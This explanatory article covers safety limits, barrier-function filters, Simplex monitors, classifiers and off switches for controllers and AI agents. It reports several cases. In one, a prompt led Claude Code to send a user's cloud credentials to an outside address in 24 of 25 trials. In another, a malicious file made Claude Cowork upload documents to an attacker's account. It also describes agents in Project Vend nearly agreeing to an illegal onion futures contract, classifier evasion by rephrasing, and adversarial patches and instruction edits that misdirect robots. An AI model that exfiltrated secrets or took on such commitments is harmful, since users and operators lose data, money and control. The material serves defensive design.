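AP2 is still unfinished. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is to review and develop it. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 has a pre-release number. In late July, the website-analysis company Lumar still listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified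 production use by third parties.

It also has competitors. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 1 October 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on efforts to make the protocols work together. Until they do, a user who sets a separate budget under each standard has the same problem as the shop with thirty agents. The bank or card issuer sees every payment from the account, whichever standard the agent used, so the overall cap is better set there.

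### Harms that a count does not limit

If an agent can take at most *N* actions, and each can do at most *h* of harm, the total harm is at most *N* · *h*. For the refunds, *N* is 20 a day and *h* is $50. A cap on the number of actions limits only *N*, so even one action may be disastrous if *h* is large. For example, one email can reveal a password that opens every customer's account, and one command can delete the only copy of a database.

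In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of them. Each theft needed only one short transmission, which no reasonable cap on messages or data would have blocked.

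A cap on payments can also fail to limit what an agent promises to pay later. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January. The agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. At $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $540, and the contract did not cap the price. A payment limit would have applied only when the shop came to pay, after it had already taken on the debt. The contract would also have been illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them this.

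For harms like these, the operator has to reduce *h* by restricting what the agent can reach. An agent that can open only the current customer's record can't leak the others. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without deletion. Even under the last option, an agent that can overwrite a file with an empty one can erase its contents, so the operator also needs backups that the agent can't change.

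Restricting where an agent can send data can stop a secret from leaving. In the credentials test, Anthropic concluded that only such controls and a block on reading the credentials file would have worked, because the instruction came from the user and looked legitimate. But a list of permitted addresses can be too coarse. Claude Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic's servers, so its list allowed them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to those servers with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic now also blocks requests to its servers that do not carry the session's own token.

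## Choosing between a limit, an output filter and an off switch

A fixed output limit has to be strict enough for the most dangerous state. An output filter adapts to the current state, and an off switch allows every output until somebody decides to stop the controller. Both give the controller more freedom than a fixed limit does, but they depend on information that an attacker may be able to falsify.

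### Projecting onto the safe actions

At every step, a filter works out which actions are safe in the current state. If the proposed action *u* is one of them, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest safe action, which mathematicians call projection:

*v* = the action in *S*(*x*) with the smallest distance |*v* − *u*|,

where *S*(*x*) is the set of safe actions in state *x*. Suppose two pumps fill a tank, and at the present level their combined extra flow must not exceed 5. The controller proposes 3 for one pump and 4 for the other. The nearest safe pair is 2 and 3, so the filter takes 1 from each.

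With a single actuator, the safe actions usually form an interval, so the projection is a clamp whose limits depend on the state. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows when a filter for several actuators also reduces exactly to such clamps. Other filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that avoid this by building the projection into the network. This saves computing time, but replacing the network also removes the filter.

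It is harder to find *S*(*x*), because an action can be harmless now and still lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, deal with this by using a control barrier function. This is a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. In every safe state, the actuator must be able to deliver at least one action for which

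d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*,

where *α* is a positive number. (The paper also allows other increasing functions of *h* that are zero at *h* = 0.) The filter permits only actions that satisfy this condition. They may bring the system closer to danger, but only at a rate that shrinks with the remaining margin. If *h* starts at 10 and *α* is 1 per second, *h* can fall to 3.7 after one second and 1.4 after two, but it never reaches zero. Some earlier methods did not let *h* fall at all, which would stop a car from ever driving towards anything.

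### A braking example

A car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *D*. Its brakes can slow it by at most *b* = 5 m/s², so it needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*).

If *a* is the car's acceleration, *D* shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance grows at the rate *va*/*b*. The barrier condition becomes −*v* − *va*/*b* ≥ −*αh*, which gives

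*a* ≤ *b* · (*αh*/*v* − 1).

At 20 metres per second the braking distance is 40 metres. Suppose *α* is 1 per second and a corrupted controller proposes an acceleration of +2 at each of these distances:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Executed acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +10 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
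| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter can require an action such as braking, and it never requires more than full braking as long as *h* is at least zero. A limit, such as a constant cap on acceleration, can only rule actions out. It could not protect this car, which would hit the obstacle even if it just held its speed.

Ames and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which a car set to drive at 22 metres per second approaches a slower one from 150 metres behind. The program had to keep a safe gap but could give up the desired speed. The car reached that speed while the road was clear, then slowed to match the car in front.

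### Simplex

Whereas a filter corrects single actions, the Simplex design replaces the whole controller when danger is near. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that the designers trust, and a monitor that selects which one to use. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. NASA's F-15, which could return to its conventional control program, followed the same pattern.

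The trusted controller can perform much worse than the learned one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), engineers deliberately give up capability so that they can analyse the trusted controller and predict its behaviour. It also has to be a different program, because a second copy of the learned controller would have the same faults.

The monitor must hand over control while the trusted controller can still recover. In the unstable system discussed earlier, a deviation grows by half its size per second, and an actuator with a limit of 1 can correct any deviation below 2. Suppose the designers have proved that the trusted controller recovers from deviations of up to 1.8, and the monitor checks the state every half second. A compromised controller pushing outwards at full force can take the system from 0.96 to 1.8 between two checks,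 so the monitor has to hand over at 0.96. If it checks every tenth of a second, it can wait until 1.61.

Limiting the learned controller's output helps here. If a limiter caps that output at 0.3 while the trusted controller can still use the full force of 1, the half-second monitor can wait until 1.27.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the learned controller gets only as much freedom as the trusted controller's proven recovery region allows. They increase this freedom by choosing among several trusted controllers according to the situation. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions another refinement, in which the trusted controller sends some information to the learned one to avoid unnecessary handovers. Filters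 also require computation at every step and tend to make the actuator chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

### Knowing the state

A false reading can make a filter allow outputs it should block, as in the tank whose sensor reported 0 when the level was 7. It can also make a Simplex monitor leave a corrupted controller in charge.

Tiny position errors can matter if the filter calculates speed from successive positions. With 100 readings a second, an error of one centimetre either way in each reading can change the calculated speed by 2 metres per second. For the car at 50 metres, the highest permitted acceleration then varies between −0.1 and −4.6 m/s². The correct value is −2.5 m/s².

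Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, proves that rapid small disturbances can make such a filter demand more than any given actuator can deliver. Smoothing the readings doesn't solve the problem, since smoothed readings lag and can still look safe after the system has crossed the boundary. Malik presents this as a basic flaw of barrier functions, which seems too strong because the proof treats the filter as if it differentiated its readings, and many filters instead measure speed with a separate sensor and calculate the rest from a model. His remedy builds the smoothing into the barrier condition, and it kept a simulated system safe in every run.

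If the designer knows how far a reading can be wrong, the filter can allow for it. In the tank with *a* = 0.9 and danger at 8, an upward action is safe if it stays below 8 − 0.9*x*. Suppose an attacker can falsify the reading by at most 2. The filter then adds 2 to every reading before it applies the rule. When the true level is 7, the reading is at least 5, so the filter permits only upward actions below 8 − 0.9 × 7 = 1.7, which are safe. This leaves the controller less freedom. At a reading of 0, for example, the limit on an upward action falls from 8 to 6.2.

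#### How GUARDIAN works

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) extends this idea to controllers that estimate the state with a neural network, for example from camera images. An error of known size in the image can produce a small or large error in the estimate, depending on the situation, so the filter recalculates the estimate error at each step.

1. Before operation, a program calculates a value *V*(*x*) for every state by treating the future as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbances. *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin to danger that occurs if both sides play perfectly. If it is zero or more, some way of acting keeps the system safe for ever.
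2. During operation, the filter assumes that an attacker has changed each number in the observation by at most *ε*. It uses CROWN, the method described earlier for bounding a network's output, to enclose every estimate that the true observation could have produced. It then adds the network's ordinary error, which the designer has measured in advance. The result is a box of states that contains the true one.
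3. The filter finds the lowest *V* that the proposed action could lead to, over all states in the box and all disturbances. If this is zero or more, the action passes. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the best worst case.

The proof requires the states in the box that are near danger to share a safe direction. If an aircraft may be close to the left edge of a runway, steering right helps whatever its exact position. If the box is so wide that the aircraft could be close to either edge, steering right could prevent an accident or cause one. The designer can check in advance that a common direction exists near each edge, but only the running system can check whether the box is small enough.

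#### What the tests found

All three tests were simulations. In the first, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a runway 20 metres wide, and a network estimated its position from small camera images. The attacker changed the images to mislead the network. Without a filter the aircraft left the runway, and with GUARDIAN it stayed on. At one point the box extended past the runway's edge, so the filter could not confirm that every state in it was safe and commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the observations, and all stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, which fit within the 0.1 seconds between the controller's actions.

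In the second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and the attacker could falsify each distance by up to 0.05 metres. Some runs left the permitted area under a standard filter, which makes no allowance for error in the estimate. GUARDIAN kept every run inside. When the landmarks were arranged in a triangle, the same false distances caused larger errors in some places. GUARDIAN's box grew there, and the vehicle kept further from the edge.

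The third test compared GUARDIAN with three filters that use barrier functions and allow for uncertain readings. One let the system leave the safe set, and the other two were more cautious than necessary. When the error was doubled, one of the cautious filters could no longer find a permitted action. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that these filters were not designed to withstand attacks, so the comparison is a little unfair.

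The guarantee covers systems with one control input, although the researchers could split the vehicle in the second test into two such systems. The computation needed to find *V* also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For security, the main weakness is *ε*. If an attacker can replace the whole camera image, there is no useful *ε*, and the box may not contain the true state.

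### When the actuator cannot deliver the safe action

A filter can choose only among actions that the actuator can carry out. Ames and colleagues started with a simpler barrier for their car, a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s this allows a gap of 36 metres, but a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is stationary, the barrier condition requires braking at 11 m/s² at that gap, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The researchers therefore designed further barriers that account for the limits on braking force, and with these the simulated car began to brake earlier.

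A security limit on the same actuator changes this calculation. If a limiter caps braking at 2.5 m/s², the braking distance at 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres. A filter designed for 5 m/s² would brake too late, and the limiter would then reduce the braking it commanded. The designer has to use the capped value in the filter.

Safety requirements can also conflict with each other or with what the equipment can do. One danger may require an action of at least +3 while another allows at most +2, or safety may require +3 from a pump that can deliver only 2. For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues derive inequalities that identify in advance the states where this happens. No proposal from the controller, however extreme, changes whether a safe action exists in the current state. But a corrupted controller can try to steer the system towards states with few safe actions, so the designer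 has to prove that every state the filter allows has at least one.

Such a proof is often infeasible for complicated systems. *Safe control under input limits with neural control barrier functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) studies a simulated drone with a pendulum balanced on top, a system with ten state variables. With a barrier designed by hand, staying safe required more than the motors could deliver in about 21 per cent of the sampled states at the edge of the safe set. Training a neural network to serve as the barrier reduced this to 1 per cent. The drone then stayed within the safe set in 99.0 to 99.6 per cent of simulated runs, compared with about 80 per cent for the hand-designed barrier. That is a large improvement for ordinary use, but an attacker would search for the remaining failures.

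When a filter returns no action, there may be no safe action, or the optimisation program may have failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) stresses the need to tell these cases apart, and proposes a calculation that checks directly, in a finite number of steps, whether a safe action exists. If the program failed, the filter should try again or use a simpler program, but if no safe action exists, it should choose whichever action does the least harm.

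The filter's model can also go out of date. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier in which the braking distance is *mv*²/(2*F*), where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed and *F* its greatest braking force. A load that doubles the mass therefore doubles the braking distance at the same speed. The method links the filter to the vehicle's engineering models, so that a recorded change in mass or brakes updates the filter automatically. The filter still won't account for brake wear that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who can edit the engineering models can loosen it.

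### Filtering language

Whether a software agent's output is dangerous often depends on what it means. A cap can limit the number of emails but can't distinguish a newsletter from an email that reveals a password. A classifier, usually another language model, checks each proposed output and allows or blocks it. It can check whether a refund fits the complaint, whether an attachment contains customers' data, or whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a poison.

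A classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a day, 10 of which leak a secret, and the classifier blocks 95 per cent of the leaks and 1 per cent of the harmless messages. Each day it blocks about 100 harmless messages and nine or ten leaks, and it misses about one leak every two days. More than nine in ten of the blocked messages are false alarms, so a person reviewing them may start to approve them without reading.

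The classifier's 95 per cent catch rate applies to ordinary leaks, but an attacker can rephrase a message until one version passes. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64 per cent. Real attackers may do better because they learn from each refusal. The message may also contain instructions addressed to the classifier.

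A numerical cap also helps here. If the system locks the agent's account after three blocked messages, the attacker's chance of success in this example falls to about 14 per cent.

### Off switches and safe states

An off switch works only if someone notices the problem in time to act and the system has a safe state to enter. It must also act from outside the controller. For a software agent, that means revoking its credentials or shutting down the machine it runs on, since a corrupted agent may ignore a message telling it to stop.

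Doing nothing is safe for openpilot because an attentive driver can take over, but a balancing robot has no such backup. In the unstable system above, switching off the controller at a deviation of 0.1 lets the deviation grow to 2 within six seconds, and by then no correction can bring it back.

When a humanoid robot near a person has no safe action left, its best option may be to fall in a harmless direction. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that chooses the action with the least predicted harm when it finds no safe one. After a strong push, their robot stopped trying to balance, fell away from the area where a person would be, and protected its head and hands. In simulated walking, it stayed clear of that area 99.95 per cent of the time and kept 97 per cent of its unfiltered performance. The filter relies on a learned estimate of harm, and Zhang and colleagues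 do not claim a formal guarantee for it, but cutting the robot's power would give no control over the direction of the fall.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its off switch has to hand control to a pilot or another program. That makes the off switch a Simplex design, which needs a trusted controller that can recover from the aircraft's current state.

Stopping can also do harm when many machines stop at once. On 28 April 2025, the voltage in the Spanish power grid rose too high, and protective equipment began to disconnect power plants, as it is meant to. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further when they disconnected, and more plants then disconnected too. Within seconds nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and the Spanish grid was not fully restored until early the next morning. The Spanish government's investigation found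 that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allow it. No AI or attacker was to blame. Disconnection is a sensible safe state for a single plant, but the designer of an off switch also has to consider what happens if every unit uses it at once.

An attacker who can trigger the off switch can stop the system deliberately, or keep a factory or a shop closed. Making the switch harder to trigger is not always an improvement. If either of two sensors can stop the system, an attacker who controls one can stop it at will, but if both have to agree, the same attacker can prevent a necessary stop. With three sensors and a rule that any two decide, an attacker who controls only one can neither force nor prevent a stop. An attacker who finds a flaw common to all three can still do both.

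### Loss before shutdown

A budget limits how fast losses can grow, and an off switch limits how long they can go on. With a token bucket that holds *B* and refills at rate *r*, the loss before shutdown is at most

*B* + *r* · (detection time + stopping time).

Suppose the shop's support agent draws refunds from a bucket that holds $200 and refills at $200 an hour. An attack begins when the bucket is full. The staff notice it after three hours and need another half hour to revoke the agent's access. The loss is at most $200 + $200 × 3.5 = $900.

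An agent that pays out $50 a minute would lose $10,500 in the same time if it had only the off switch. With only the budget, the loss would be at most $33,800 after a week but would keep growing until someone intervened.

The designer can also solve the formula for time. If the shop can bear a loss of $500, detection and stopping together may take at most (500 − 200)/200 = 1.5 hours. If the staff can't be that fast at night, the refill rate has to be lower then.

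An empty bucket is a useful alarm because honest customers rarely cause one, but an attacker who takes slightly less than $200 an hour never empties the bucket. The staff need another way to notice that attacker, such as comparing refunds with complaints. The formula also assumes that the shutdown cancels every refund still waiting. If the payment service carries out queued refunds after the agent has lost its access, they add to the stopping time.

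### Rules for trading and for robots

The European Union already requires both pre-trade checks and an off switch for algorithmic trading. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to check orders before they reach the market. The checks include a permitted price range, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages. Article 12 requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

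The order cap and the kill function depend on each other. Suppose a firm caps each order at €100,000, and a faulty algorithm sends ten orders a second. Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of the event. If the alert takes the full five seconds and a trader takes another 55 to use the kill function, the algorithm will have sent orders worth €60 million, each within the cap. The kill function can't undo orders that other traders have already accepted.

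Article 15 therefore also requires a limit on repeated executions. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The limit triggers this off switch automatically, so staff don't have to notice the problem first. If the limit is 20, the loss in this example stops at orders worth €2 million.

Standards for robots that share a workspace with people treat stopping and force limiting as different methods. ISO/TS 15066, much of which was incorporated into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, calls the stopping method speed and separation monitoring. The robot must slow down or stop before a person can reach it, so the required distance depends on how far both can move before it does. If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds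 to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25. They must therefore be at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. If a speed limit halves the robot's speed and its braking time, the minimum falls to 0.49 metres before the same allowance.

The other method, power and force limiting, permits contact but caps its force according to the part of the body. For a hand, the specification gives limits of 140 newtons if the robot pins it and 280 for a brief impact. Because this method doesn't rely on sensors to detect an approaching person, it protects better when an attacker has blinded them. It also helps when the arm is pressing on a hand, where stopping may keep the hand trapped, but it gives little protection if the robot is holding a knife.

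A designer also has to choose how the machine stops. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting the power at once, braking under power before cutting it, and braking with the power left on. A robot that holds a heavy part by suction may drop it if the power is cut, so the stopped state has to be safe for the load as well as the arm.

### Comparison

| Approach | What it must trust | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails | When to combine it |
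|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The limiter, and the model used to set the limit | Any action above the limit, whatever the cause | Strong actions, even when they are safe or needed | Permitted actions add up, or the right action is missing | Always, as the outermost layer, if the honest controller can work within it |
| State-based filter | The sensors, the model and the actuator's real strength | Actions that are dangerous in the present state | Computation, and caution in proportion to the uncertainty | False readings, an outdated model or no safe action left | With a fixed limit that holds when the sensors are false |
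| Simplex | The monitor, its sensors and the trusted controller | A bad controller, before recovery becomes impossible | A second controller, and poorer performance after a handover | The monitor hands over too late, or too often | When the system can't safely stop, with a tighter limit on the learned controller |
| Classifier | Its own judgement of the content | Harmful messages that no number reveals | Delay, and blocked harmless messages | Rephrased attacks, or instructions aimed at the classifier | With a cap on attempts and on what one message can do |
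| Off switch | Detection, the path to the switch and the safe state | Everything the controller does from then on | The whole service while it is off | It comes too late, an attacker triggers it, or stopping does harm | With a budget that keeps the loss bearable until it acts |

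## Testing what an attacker can do inside the limit

Someone has to test whatever combination of limits, filters and switches the designer chooses. The tester first checks that the limiter holds, because searching for harmful actions inside the limit means little if it doesn't. The tester then replaces the controller with an attacker and looks for the worst result that permitted actions can produce.

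### The limiter on its own

The tank's limiter should keep every command between −165 and +165 litres per second. The tester checks this by disconnecting the controller and sending commands directly.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Values near the limit | Sends 164.9, 165 and 165.1, then the same numbers with a minus sign | 165.1 becomes 165, and the smaller values pass |
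| Values far beyond it | Sends 900, nine million and infinity | The result is 165 each time |
| "Not a number" | Sends it once, followed by ordinary commands | A fixed command replaces it, and the ordinary commands then work as usual |
| Wrong units | Commands far too much and measures the flow in the pipe | The meter never shows more than 330 litres per second |
| Stale settings | Lowers the limit during operation, then restores an old backup | The newest limit applies |
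| Restart | Cuts the power during an attack and keeps sending large commands | Nothing passes before the limits have loaded, and budgets resume where they stopped |

Programmers often write a clamp as "if *u* is greater than *U*, set *u* to *U*", with a matching line for the lower limit. Any such comparison with "not a number" is false, so neither line acts and the value reaches the valve. A clamp can also be written with min and max. In Python, max(−165, min(*u*, 165)) turns "not a number" into −165 and shuts the valve, but swapping the inner terms to min(165, *u*) gives +165 and opens the valve fully. The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, so the tester has to run the actual code to see which result it gives.

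A "not a number" value does more damage in a limiter with memory. A rate limiter adds a permitted change to its previous output, so once one output is "not a number", every later one is too. In a token bucket, subtracting the value from the balance makes the balance "not a number" as well. A rule that rejects an action when the balance is less than the cost then never rejects anything again, so a single bad command disables the budget. Token buckets also need a test with negative amounts, because subtracting −1,000 tokens adds 1,000.

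A test that only compares numbers can miss a mistake in the units. If someone enters a steering limit of 0.5 degrees into a program that uses radians, the program permits nearly 29 degrees.

If the limit varies with a sensor reading, the tester should also disconnect the sensor, because the limiter might keep using the last value it received. An aircraft that accelerates while its airspeed reading is frozen would keep the wide rudder limit meant for low speed. After a short wait without a new reading, the limiter should switch to its tightest setting.

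Restarts matter most for budgets. The tank's bucket holds 3,000 litres and refills at 50 litres per second, which allows at most 183,000 litres in an hour. If the limiter starts up with a full bucket, an attacker who can crash it once a minute can get up to 360,000 litres in an hour. The limiter should store the balance where it survives a restart, and start with an empty bucket if the stored balance is missing.

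An ordinary computer can test a clamp without memory on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit command. A rate limiter's output also depends on its previous output, which raises the number of combinations to about 18 quintillion, so the designer needs a mathematical proof instead.

Neither method covers the wiring. According to *Safety*, comma.ai tests each openpilot release with software in the loop, with hardware in the loop and in a vehicle. Software-in-the-loop tests usually run the program with a simulated machine, and hardware-in-the-loop tests run it on its real processor. A wrong unit or a forgotten second cable may show up only when the real equipment is connected.

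### An attacker in place of the controller

The attacking program may choose any permitted action at every step, and it should know the limits and the state of the system. Four simple patterns are worth trying before any elaborate search:

- Constant extremes. The program holds each actuator at one end of its range, in every combination. Two pumps have four combinations.
- Alternation. It switches between the extremes at many different speeds, because the harmful speed is often the system's own rhythm. Suppose a load hangs from a crane that can move 0.1 metres either side of its centre. If the crane jumps to one end and stays there, the load swings at most 0.2 metres from the centre. If it changes ends at the end of every swing, the load reaches 0.2 metres, then 0.4, and a full metre on the fifth swing (ignoring friction).
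- Slow drift. It moves the command in steps too small to trigger an alarm. In the tank whose deviations never fade, a test of 500 steps would miss the earlier attack that took 800.
- Repetition after a reset. The tester lists everything that can renew an allowance, such as timers, counters, approvals and new sessions. The program uses up the allowance, triggers the reset and starts again. For software agents, the list includes splitting a payment among several agents.

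Optimisation software can then look for sequences that people would be unlikely to think of, like the oscillation that made the simulated vehicles collide. Random attacks are a poor substitute. If one starting moment in 10,000 is vulnerable, 1,000 attacks at random moments have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but an attacker who can read the sensors can wait for it.

### openpilot in 2022

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested an attacker of this kind on openpilot, whose limits are meant to give the driver time to react. They connected version 0.8.9 to the CARLA driving simulator. In each run, the car cruised at 60 miles per hour towards a slower car.

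The malicious program read openpilot's internal messages to get the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the car in front. It then waited for a dangerous moment. For example, it steered outwards if the car came within 10 centimetres of the edge of its lane. It limited acceleration to 2 m/s², braking to 3.5 m/s² and steering changes to 0.25 degrees to stay within openpilot's safety limits.

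Of 1,440 runs, 83.4 per cent ended in a hazard, meaning the car got too close to the one in front, stopped for no reason or left its lane. There was no warning in 99.7 per cent of these cases. Collisions occurred in 44.5 per cent of all runs. There were no hazards without an attack. Attacks with random starting times and durations caused hazards in 39.8 per cent of runs, although they used stronger commands.

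Timing matters because the limit leaves a driver much less time to react when the car is already near the edge of the lane. At the sideways acceleration calculated earlier from openpilot's current limit, about 2.5 m/s², a car covers the last 10 centimetres to the edge in less than 0.3 seconds.

The simulated driver makes the overall figure hard to interpret. It reacted after 2.5 seconds to warnings and to commands or speeds beyond set thresholds, but it did not react to seeing the car leave its lane. As modeled, the driver would therefore rarely notice an attack that stayed inside the limits. This hardly affects 570 of the 1,201 hazards, because they came from types of attack that took less than 1.5 seconds on average, which is shorter than the driver's reaction time. The other types took between 2.8 and 5 seconds on average, so a real driver might have prevented some of those hazards.

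The simulation also left out emergency braking and the panda, the device that enforces the limits in a real car. Zhou and colleagues chose commands that the panda should accept, but did not test them on it. The figures describe software from several years ago. They are still good evidence that an attacker can do harm without exceeding a limit, but weak evidence about how today's openpilot would perform.

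### Robots with bounded movements

More recent tests have attacked robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source model of this kind. For each dimension of a movement, the model divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its training data into 256 steps, so no image or instruction can make it choose a value outside that range.

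In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed pattern, 18 centimetres square, in view of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 per cent at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. The attacker needed some inside information about the model and a recording of the start of a task, but could not alter the robot's software. In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera images barely weakened the attack.

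The researchers report no physical trials with a harmless patch in the same place, so part of the fall could come from having any unfamiliar object in view. That part is probably small. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made this comparison in simulation with another model, π0-FAST, and the robot failed 14.5 per cent of its tasks without a patch, 20.8 per cent with a harmless patch and 100 per cent with the attacker's.

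A robot that merely stops also fails its task, so these figures are a better measure of lost usefulness than of danger. An earlier attack on OpenVLA, by a different Wang and Han and their colleagues, aimed for large wrong movements. Their paper, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), reports that it succeeded in more than 43 per cent of trials on a real arm. The arm moved erratically, which they consider a serious risk to people nearby.

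In simulation, the strongest attack tested made the robot fail nearly every task, though it shifted the targeted parts of the movement by only about a fifth of the largest deviation the bounds allow. Slightly tighter bounds would therefore probably not have helped much.

The movements in an attack can also look normal. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, made small changes to the written instruction so that the robot completed a different task. In their example, someone tells the robot to put a bowl on the stove, and it puts the bowl on a plate. The altered instruction could not mention the plate, but a misspelling such as "staove" was allowed. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on seven of nine models. The robot also needs to reach, lift and release objects for its intended work, so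 no limit on the size of these movements could allow one task and block the other.

A tester should therefore record harm separately from failure. *SABER* (2026), another framework for attacking these models, measures how often the robot fails, how much longer its action sequences become, and how many more constraints it violates.

### The limit that reset on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air gets too large, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. This makes the control column feel heavier, as the certification rules require.

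MCAS had a size limit and a rate limit. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US aviation regulator, one activation could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second. But the pilots' own corrections renewed the allowance:

1. A single faulty sensor reported a large angle and kept reporting it.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots pressed a switch on the control wheel to move the stabilizer back.
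4. When they released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from wherever it was. Suppose MCAS adds 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse 1 degree. After four rounds, the stabilizer is 6 degrees further towards nose-down. In the accidents, repeated commands moved it so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the smaller tail surface that the control column moves.

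A tester who checked only one activation would have seen the output stay within the limit. To find the fault, the tester would have had to keep the false reading in place while a pilot kept making corrections.

On the flight before the first crash, the same aircraft had a similar fault, and the crew switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the problem with existing procedures. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while work on a permanent fix continued. But one crew's recovery was weak evidence that others would manage the same, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

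Boeing's redesign put several caps on MCAS:

- It compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can activate only once each time the measured angle becomes too large, and resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold.
- The pilots' switches pause it without renewing its allowance. The total for each such event cannot exceed one full command, which is at most 2.5 degrees.
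- It stops if the stabilizer passes a reference position, chosen so that the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

A false signal that swung between high and low could still look like a series of separate events. Boeing added signal processing to guard against this, but the last cap seems the most valuable protection because it limits the stabilizer's position regardless of the number of commands.

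### Evidence for two different claims

"The output cannot exceed the limit" is a claim about the limiter and its surroundings. It should name the quantity, the period and whatever renews the allowance. For the original MCAS, "no more than 2.5 degrees per activation" was true, and "no more than 2.5 degrees in total" was false. To justify the claim, the designer needs

- a proof or a complete test that covers every possible command and everything the limiter remembers, including "not a number"
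- confirmation that the installed software is the version that passed
- an inspection of every route to the actuator, together with attempts to change the limiter or get around it from a fully compromised controller
- measurements at the actuator, in physical units, that include restarts and lost signals.

None of this requires knowing what the controller has learned. That the system is safe is a much larger claim, which also requires evidence about the controlled system and the people around it.

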